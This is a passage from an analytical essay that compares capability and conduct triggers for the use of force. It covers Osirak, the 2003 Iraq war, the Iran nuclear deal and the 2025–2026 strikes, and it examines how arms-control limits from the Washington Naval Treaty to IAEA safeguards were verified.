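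Within days of Russia's invasion, those governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and sent Ukraine arms. Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting, but 141 states condemned the invasion in the General Assembly. Most of those states imposed no sanctions, and China and India bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying. President Joe Biden refused to send American troops or enforce a no-fly zone because he did not want a direct war with a nuclear power. Russia's nuclear weapons probably limited the response more than its veto did, because few governments would have wanted to use force even if the Council had been free to authorise it.

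Foreign arms helped Ukraine survive as an independent state, an outcome many officials had not expected. At the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country, and American-led talks had not produced a ceasefire. The United States had approved almost no new aid that year. In December the EU agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years and to keep the Russian reserves frozen.

### The Osirak raid

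On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was within months of starting up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radiation over the city. Nobody doubted that the reactor existed, but the evidence about its purpose was mixed. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors visited the site, and French technicians were due to work there for years. But Iraq had also chosen an unusually powerful research reactor and bought Italian equipment that could separate small amounts of plutonium.

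The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It considered Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspection. The United States voted in favour. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* recounts the US position that a state's capacity to destroy another was not by itself a sufficient ground for defensive force. But the United States had also made sure that the resolution contained no sanctions, and Israel faced few consequences beyond a delay of some weeks in receiving American fighter aircraft.

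Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 to challenge the long-held view that the raid was a clear success. She found that Iraq's nuclear work before 1981 had lacked direction and a firm mandate to produce a weapon. Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material while inspectors and French staff were watching. The raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to back a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also closed off the plutonium route and pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

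Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes it harder to credit the raid with preventing an Iraqi bomb. The raid destroyed a reactor that outsiders could watch and helped to create a secret weapons programme. Its defenders can answer that Saddam was interested in nuclear weapons before 1981 and might have turned to Osirak later, perhaps after expelling the inspectors. It is possible that Iraq would then have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the secret programme, and both came about because of that invasion.

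### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The limits in Resolution 687 gave the United States and Britain a better legal argument in 2003 than fear of Iraqi weapons alone would have. The Bush administration had promoted a doctrine of early action, but as Just Security points out, its formal legal case was that Iraq had materially breached the ceasefire terms. The Security Council had unanimously declared Iraq in material breach in November 2002 and given it a final opportunity to comply. France, Germany and Russia did not accept that this authorised an invasion without a further Council decision.

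American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned the next month. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN system, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The chief inspector for other weapons, Hans Blix, said he needed months to finish. The invasion began on 20 March, with troops from the United States, Britain, Australia and Poland.

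The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country and reported in 2004. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, apart from a small number of old chemical shells. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but it had broken the limit on missile range. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

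Supporters of the war have stressed the last finding, about Saddam's intentions, because support for the sanctions was already weakening. But an intention to rearm some day was a reason to keep the inspectors in Iraq, and they were working there until the UN withdrew them two days before the invasion. Unlike Israel at Osirak, the invading governments were also wrong about the capability itself. About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

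Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, although Libya had been seeking an end to sanctions for years. North Korea, by contrast, said the war showed the need for a strong deterrent, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent normally needed for a bomb, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It would also run only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years and accept closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. In exchange,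 the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

The negotiators found a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia could still block a new resolution against Iran, but it could not stop the old sanctions from "snapping back". This worked only because Russia and China had agreed to it in advance.

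Critics objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. Jervis's warning that leaders cannot bind their successors is usually a reason to worry about the rising state, but here it applied to the United States, one of the enforcers.

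The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, and the UN sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The parties had designed the snapback as an early and fairly mild response, but by the time it was used, Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran.

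### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors account for nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium, but it was less clear whether Iran was turning it into a weapon. Israel cited secret intelligence that it was. Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres, two academics critical of the strikes, note that the US director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not pursuing nuclear weapons.

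The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the United States and Iran had ended a round of talks in Geneva by agreeing to continue. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on American bases and on Gulf states that had not joined the attack, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) reports nearly 2,000 deaths across the region in the first weeks.

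No other state joined the opening attack. Australia supported it politically. Spain restricted military cooperation, as Britain did at first, and other European governments later refused to help reopen the strait by force. China and Russia called for an emergency meeting of the Security Council and, according to Security Council Report (2026), described the attack as an "unprovoked and reckless" act of aggression. The United States could veto any resolution against itself. But on 11 March the Council adopted *Resolution 2817* (2026) after Bahrain and other Arab states complained about Iran's missile and drone attacks on them. Iran had retaliated against neighbours that had not attacked it, which gave the Council a clear act to respond to, and no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

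### What the two governments told the Security Council

The United States and Israel each wrote to the Council in June 2025 and March 2026. Their letters mixed claims about what Iran had done with claims about what it would soon be able to do.

| Letter | Claims about past acts | Claims about future capability |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, June 2025 | Missile attacks in April and October 2024, support for armed groups, bombings abroad | Faster secret work on a bomb, and a plan to make 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years |
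| United States, June 2025 | Attacks on American forces and on Israel, directly and through militias | Capacity to enrich uranium, and the danger that Iran would obtain and use a bomb |
| Israel, March 2026 | Attacks on Israel, and breaches of the resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal | Nuclear and missile forces that would soon be too advanced to stop |
| United States, March 2026 | The 1979 hostage crisis, later bombings, over 100 attacks in 2021–24 | Missile production meant to shield a rebuilt nuclear programme |

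In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Israel's ambassador and foreign minister, Danon and Sa'ar (2025), called the first operation the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but did not cite Article 51, the UN Charter's provision on self-defence. The US Mission to the United Nations cited Article 51 in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, which described the aim as destroying Iran's enrichment capacity and argued that Iran's long record of attacks made a potential bomb more dangerous.

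The US Mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026* devoted more of its argument to past acts. The mission wanted any judgement of the threat's "imminence, gravity and scope" to take account of decades of Iranian conduct as well as the danger of nuclear weapons and missiles. Israel's letter of the same day was more direct about capability. According to extracts in Meletis (2026), *The attack on Iran at the UN*, Israel argued that unless it acted at once, Iran's forces would soon reach a stage where no effective defence was possible.

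In both years the legal case rested mostly on past acts, while the capability explained the timing and choice of targets. Attacks by militias in Iraq do not explain why the United States bombed an enrichment plant at Fordow. American officials also put more weight on capability when they addressed other audiences. Iran Watch (2026) records that the American delegate told the Council on the first day of the war that Iran must never be able to threaten the world with a nuclear weapon. The White House (2026) told Congress that Iran was still seeking the means to possess and use one.

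Still, Iran's record was probably more than a pretext. The United States and Israel would hardly have bombed a friendly government that held the same uranium. Their trigger was a capability held by a state that had attacked them or their allies, which is close to Vattel's combination of power and signs of bad intent.

Israel said in June 2025 that it was the last moment to act, and said much the same eight and a half months later. This repetition is a problem for its claim about a closing window, because either the first operation had gained very little time or June 2025 had not been the last chance to act.

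### The legal argument over Iran

The fullest defence came from the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (April 2026). He argued that Iran had started an armed conflict through its own attacks, including missile barrages against Israel in 2024, and those of groups it directed. In his view, the June 2025 ceasefire did not end that conflict, because it was only a pause for negotiation and all sides were planning for more fighting. He maintained that a state in a continuing conflict need not show before each operation that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate. He added that the operation would meet those last two tests anyway.

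Rubinstein said explicitly that the United States was not relying on imminence, but in a footnote he made an argument about capability that may be more persuasive than his main one. He wrote that self-defence cannot sensibly require a state to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop that enemy may come before it has the weapon. He also cited Bethlehem's principles, under which the likelihood of later opportunities to act is a factor in judging imminence.

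Writers outside the American government had made similar arguments. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Primacy of Jus in Bello in an Ongoing Armed Conflict* (2025) defended Israel's first operation as part of a conflict dating from at least April 2024 or, failing that, as preventive self-defence. *Yes, Israel’s war with Iran is legal*, published by the Israeli policy institute JPPI, also described the 2025 and 2026 campaigns as rounds of one war, but acknowledged that many international lawyers disagree.

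Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* sets out the main objections. The existence of an armed conflict determines which rules protect soldiers and civilians, but not who had the right to start or resume fighting. Even the capture of one soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been in one since 2014, but nobody concludes that this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. The speech that Rubinstein cited for his rule about continuing conflicts concerned armed groups and dealt only with imminence. The Trump administration had itself announced that the June 2025 war was over.

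The facts of the earlier attacks are also in dispute. Iran's two missile barrages in 2024 each followed an Israeli attack. The first of those Israeli attacks hit an Iranian government building in Damascus. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between June 2025 and February 2026. Under the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment, arming a militia does not by itself make the militia's attacks the supplier's own.

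The critics' argument is stronger. If an unsettled conflict gave each side a standing right to attack, India or Pakistan could have claimed one after their four days of fighting in May 2025, since neither ruled out fighting again. Such a conduct trigger would have almost no limits, because one old attack would justify a state in starting a new war whenever it chose.

The last-chance argument is harder to dismiss, since there might be no warning of a bomb built at a hidden site. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer whose view Just Security summarised in 2025, replied that the law allows force against an attack that has begun or is imminent, but not against a weapons programme that might lead to one later. The IAEA's finding of non-compliance did not entitle one state to use force either because, as Just Security noted, the agency itself had described such failures as raising questions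 for the Security Council.

Even if the law were as flexible as Rubinstein wanted, there was little evidence in February 2026 of a last chance to act. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium, and Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. American officials also gave different accounts of what they feared. Just Security contrasts Trump's claim that Iran was going to attack first with Rubio's suggestion, which he later withdrew, that the danger was Iranian retaliation for an Israeli strike. D'Alessandra accepts that the Iranian threats were real and persistent but reports that most international law experts reject the justifications given for the war.

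Iran's Mission to the United Nations objected to the strikes on its nuclear sites by citing Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The resolution strengthened Iran's legal case, but forty-five years earlier it had given Iraq little practical help.

### Iran after the strikes

The strikes of June 2025 wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants, and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that they also ended inspectors' access. Inspectors still had no access a year and a half later. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) cites European and other Western officials who believed much of the highly enriched uranium was probably buried in a fortified site near Natanz. One European official thought the war had worsened the nuclear problem and strengthened Iran's hardliners, and another saw every reason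 for Iran to start a secret programme. These officials were anonymous and relied on intelligence that others cannot check, but their fears resemble what Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq.

The fighting mostly stopped with a ceasefire in April 2026. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), a memorandum in June would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz and expired in August. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026) reports that in November the spokesman of an Iranian parliamentary committee, who was not speaking for the government, called leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty a serious national demand.

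The United States and Iran were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships, while tankers were hitting mines in the strait. Finucane and Ingber argued in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026) that American attacks on neutral ships pointed to Charter violations against four countries. Israel's defence minister had accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without giving details, and said that Israel would not allow it. Iran called the accusation propaganda.

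Trump said in November that he would attack Iran again because it could not have a nuclear weapon, and JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) cites a report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive. So far, the attacks have made Iran's remaining capability harder to measure, which would make any later capability trigger less reliable. Supporters of the war can point out that Iran had no known bomb, had lost its main enrichment plants and was under heavy economic pressure, and they may claim success if it never builds a weapon.

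### When states attack nuclear programmes

Most countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons were never bombed for it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that both were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

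Governments therefore seem to consider who is acquiring a capability as well as how much. Nobody seriously proposed bombing Britain or France when they built nuclear weapons. Israel had fought Iraqi troops in 1948 and 1973, and the United States had been at war with Iraq in 1991. Those cases fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's pattern, as do the strikes on Iran, which came after the period their data cover. The pattern matches Walt's account of threat better than a rule that treats all states alike.

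Enforcing a capability trigger selectively avoids attacks on the many states that might approach a nuclear weapon but pose no danger to the enforcer. But it also means that the enforcer's view of its enemy decides when the trigger applies. The target can reasonably doubt that giving up the capability will be enough, and the history of the 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran more reason to doubt it.

### Limits of the comparison

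People remember these six cases because something dramatic happened. If a state gave up a weapons programme because it expected a strike, or an invasion because it expected a coalition, there was no crisis to study. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned nuclear weapons work under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s, but a list of bombing raids and wars omits both cases. Adding Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor would also make force look more successful, since Syria did not rebuild and the raid did not lead to war.

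The sample is too small to estimate a success rate. Even if attacks on weapons programmes achieved their aim half the time, three in a row would have disappointing results by chance one time in eight. The cases are also not independent. Iraq is the target in three of them, and the raid on Osirak helped to create the programme that inspectors found after the war over Kuwait. The ceasefire terms of that war then became the legal ground for the invasion of 2003.

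All three capability cases also involved bombing or invasion, while the responses to conduct ranged from trade restrictions to war. The poor results in the capability cases may therefore come more from the use of force than from the choice of trigger. The limits Iran agreed to worked for about three years without military force, until the United States withdrew.

All three targets of a capability trigger were much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. Russia is the only nuclear power among the six targets, and other states acted against it only after it had seized territory, without sending their own troops to fight. In none of these cases, therefore, did anyone try to impose a capability limit by force on a state strong enough to hit back on equal terms.

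## What has to be verified under each trigger?

A capability trigger requires a complete count, including anything the state has hidden, while a conduct trigger requires proof of what was done and who did it. Conduct often looks easier to verify, and it was when Iraq invaded Kuwait, but covert acts can be as hard to prove as hidden weapons, and some capabilities are fairly easy to count.

### Choosing something to count

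Rivals are unlikely to agree on a measure of overall power. The Composite Index of National Capability, which many political scientists use, averages a state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, energy use, iron and steel output, soldiers and military spending. It has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, when the United States was spending many times as much as China on its forces. If Norland's neighbours planned to act once it became the strongest state in the region, choosing a different index could move the date by years.

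Agreed limits avoid this problem because they apply to particular objects. The parties then need a definition, a count of everything that fits it, and some assurance that the count is complete, which is usually the hardest to get. Inspectors can visit Norland's declared bases and confirm that it has the 100 tanks it declared, but no number of these visits will prove that it has no others.

### Battleships by the ton

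The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, meaning warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, gives the final allowances as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan (a 5:5:3 ratio), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties agreed not to start any for ten years, apart from a few agreed exceptions.

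A ship's displacement depends on what it is carrying, so the treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel. According to a copy of the treaty in the National Library of New Zealand, each power had to report details of a replacement ship, including the date it laid the keel, the displacement and the main dimensions. Nobody had a right to check these reports by inspecting the ships.

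*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the powers could manage without inspectors because battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open yards. It quotes a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns. The Admiralty accepted that a small excess in tonnage might go unnoticed, but thought a large one would not.

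This was mostly right. Italy built the heavy cruiser *Gorizia* more than a tenth over the 10,000-ton limit, and the British navy got good evidence only in 1936, when the damaged ship went into dry dock at Gibraltar. But the Admiralty was too confident about detecting large excesses. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* at about 64,000 tons behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated its size for most of the Second World War. Spies could learn that a ship existed more easily than they could learn its size.

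The definition also led all five powers to build cruisers right up to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, since ships of that size did not count as capital ships. In the London treaty of 1930, Britain, Japan and the United States limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, and all five powers extended the break in battleship building to the end of 1936. Japan, where nationalist officers resented the lower ratio, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Japan left openly because it no longer wanted the limit, not because verification had failed.

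### A cap on any one state's share

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, contained something much closer to a written balance of power. It limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, with equal ceilings for the two alliances. Article VI, known as the sufficiency rule, then limited what any one state could hold, so that none would have more than "approximately one-third" of the total. The Federation of American Scientists has published the text, which gives these figures:

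| Weapon | Both alliances together | Any one state | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

Only the Soviet Union came near these caps, so in practice the rule applied to the strongest land power, with its consent. The negotiators had to be exact about what they were counting. They defined a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres. They listed vehicles that only looked like troop carriers, so that nobody could confuse the two. Storage sites had to have a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases.

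The Soviet Union still found gaps. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where they did not count. It also transferred three army divisions to its navy's coastal forces and claimed this exempted their equipment. The other parties rejected the claim, and in June 1991 the Soviet government agreed to offset that equipment. The parties could easily see the transfer but disagreed about what the rule meant.

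By the mid-1990s the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But the Soviet Union had broken up before the treaty came into force, and its successors divided its allowance among themselves. Russia's share was 6,400 tanks, less than half the cap for a single state, so the sufficiency rule no longer constrained any state. An updated treaty, signed in 1999, never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

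Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, stopped attending its consultative meetings in 2015 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). NATO's members then suspended the treaty. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023), the American adviser gave two reasons, Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine. The second reason was about conduct, although the treaty limited only weapons.

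The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually slow to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the CFE Treaty partly supports this. The United States kept sending Russia data under the treaty until 2011, although Russia had stopped supplying its own in 2007. There was a case for patience, since the other parties were still inspecting one another and hoped that Russia would return. Better inspection would not have helped, because Russia had openly stopped accepting inspections.

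### Kilograms and weeks

The IAEA counts nuclear material rather than weapons, in units called "significant quantities". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, and the threshold is 25 kilograms if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 if it is not. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. By comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

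Small amounts of plutonium are difficult to track through large plants. If a factory separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its owners can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

They also need to find out in time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb. The time allowed for detection should therefore roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts, which is about a week to ten days for plutonium metal. But the agency's normal goal for such material is to detect a theft within a month, so a well-prepared state could have a bomb before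 anyone noticed.

A related measure is breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to break its limits, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Making that much from natural uranium takes very roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. If Norland's centrifuges can do 5,000 units a year, its breakout time is a year, and with twice as many centrifuges it is six months. Breakout time depends as much on the uranium a state has already enriched as on its centrifuges. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent has already had about nine-tenths of the necessary work, so if Norland held enough of it, the original centrifuges could do the rest in about five weeks.

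This is why breakout time is a better guide than the number of centrifuges alone, and why the negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran limited both machines and stocks. But unless other governments know about every plant, they cannot use breakout time to work out how much warning they would have. It also measures only the time needed to produce the material, and building a working weapon takes longer.

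Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows that the agency often cannot vouch for a complete count. Of the states it inspected that year, 137 had accepted both full safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. It had not finished the checks needed to rule out hidden material in those 61 states, though it does not suspect them of cheating.

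In 1992, within months of their first inspections in North Korea, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found that the country's plutonium samples did not match its account of how it had made the plutonium. This indicated a probable violation, but North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The safeguards system has outlasted the naval and CFE treaties, but it too depends on other governments to act on what inspectors find.

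### Three inspections or seven

Every limit leaves some doubt about compliance, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 show this unusually clearly, because in the end the two sides were arguing about how many on-site inspections to allow each year.

Atmospheric tests were easy to detect from abroad, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, recount that scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle the doubtful cases. American officials first wanted 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified events there.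 They later asked for eight or ten, and by February 1963 for seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev generally said that three were enough.

The original American figure implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one, 20 inspections would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one test. Seven inspections would have a 53 per cent chance, and three would have a 27 per cent chance. If there were only one secret test, seven inspections would have a 7 per cent chance of catching it. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious places first, so their chances would have been better.

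Scientists could supply such percentages, but they could not show whether 53 per cent was enough. An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had been willing to settle for an imperfect system because even a moderate chance of being caught would discourage cheating. Conservative Republican senators wanted an airtight one. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) notes that Western governments also feared that weak controls would set a bad precedent. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, compared the risk of cheating with the risk of having no treaty, and thought the second was greater. This comparison is more sensible because there would be more tests, including legal ones, without a treaty.

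Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. The gap might have closed, but a misunderstanding made things worse. Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing he had offered two to four. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and there had been no interpreter. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, and was angry to find that it did not exist. In July 1963 he withdrew his own offer. Within weeks the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where compliance could be checked without inspectors. It left out underground tests, which both superpowers continued for decades.

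### Tests as evidence of capability

A nuclear test belongs partly to each trigger. It is an act with a date and a place, so a ban on testing is a rule about conduct. But it also reveals a capability, and often that is why other governments care. They had been estimating China's progress for years before its test in October 1964 confirmed that it could build a bomb. A ban also limits capability indirectly, because a state that cannot test will find it hard to develop advanced designs.

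An act such as a nuclear test makes it clear when a capability trigger applies, but it may come too late or never. South Africa secretly built six simple uranium bombs without a full test, and dismantled them before announcing in 1993 that they had existed. If Norland's neighbours were waiting for a test, they would miss an arsenal like this.

It can also be unclear whether a test took place and who conducted it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear test. Many intelligence analysts disagreed and suspected Israel, South Africa or both, but no government has admitted to conducting one.

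### When inspection is itself a danger

Khrushchev may have refused inspectors to conceal Soviet weakness rather than to cheat. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he explained that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this problem. They pointed out that a state can remove the fear that it is secretly cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Other writers had blamed that fear for the scarcity of arms control, but they still needed to explain why states so rarely allow such inspections.

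In their model, one state can secretly arm and another can watch it. A deal has to satisfy two conditions. The first, which they call the transparency requirement, is that the chance of being caught must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Leaving out discounting, their condition is

(*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)) × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*.

Here *s* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, *d* is the chance that monitors detect work that has not yet succeeded, *R* is the most that others can offer for compliance, *G* is what the weapon would be worth to the cheater, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheater loses the reward if the work succeeds as well as if it is detected, because a state that has a new weapon will want others to know.

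Suppose for Norland *R* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If secret work succeeds 10 per cent of the time, monitors have to detect it at least a third of the time. If Norland becomes more skilled and the chance of success rises to 20 per cent, monitors have to detect it at least 88 per cent of the time. A capability that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The second condition is the security requirement. Inspectors looking for banned missiles may also learn where Norland keeps its permitted ones, how well it guards its bases or how little ammunition it has. Suppose the goods in dispute are worth 100, Norland's neighbours could expect to gain 60 by war, and Norland could expect 34 if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly. That leaves 6 to share, so a deal is possible. If the neighbours learn enough from inspections to raise their expected gain from war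 to 70, no division can satisfy both sides. Norland then has to refuse such inspections, even if it is not hiding any banned missiles.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain which weapons states managed to limit between the world wars. Limits on battleships needed no inspectors, but limits on aircraft and armies did, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. Inspection was technically possible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 with some success, but Britain would not accept it at home. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers also worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

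The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the danger of inspections exposing military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but its officials realised that these would let Soviet inspectors see American stealth technology. The two governments settled for narrower rules. At one Soviet factory that still made permitted missiles, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing its design. These rules left some doubt about compliance, and the inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

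The theory also offers a different explanation for why Iraq obstructed its inspectors: Saddam Hussein feared they would help his enemies overthrow him. It is convincing on why states refuse particular kinds of inspection, but less so as a complete explanation for why arms control is rare. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can cite secrecy instead, so their statements are imperfect evidence of their motives. The National Institute for Public Policy takes the opposite view, that hostile governments will not limit the weapons they think they need, however good the inspections are. The end of the Washington treaty supports that view, since Japan left even though both sides had found the monitoring adequate.

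Two of Coe and Vaynman's remedies have been useful elsewhere. The first is a neutral inspector such as the IAEA, which can report only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it to keep everything else secret. The second is better sensors, which can replace visits. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964, but reached a similar deal in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos from space. Sensors help less with technology that has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both uses to some degree, and that states do not want to limit the civilian ones.

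The security requirement is a particular problem when Norland has never accepted the capability trigger. Under a treaty, Norland gets something in return for admitting inspectors. If its neighbours have only announced that they will act when it reaches a certain level of capability, cooperating will help them decide when to act against it and perhaps where to aim. They will therefore usually have to rely on satellites and spies, and will make mistakes as a result.

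### False alarms

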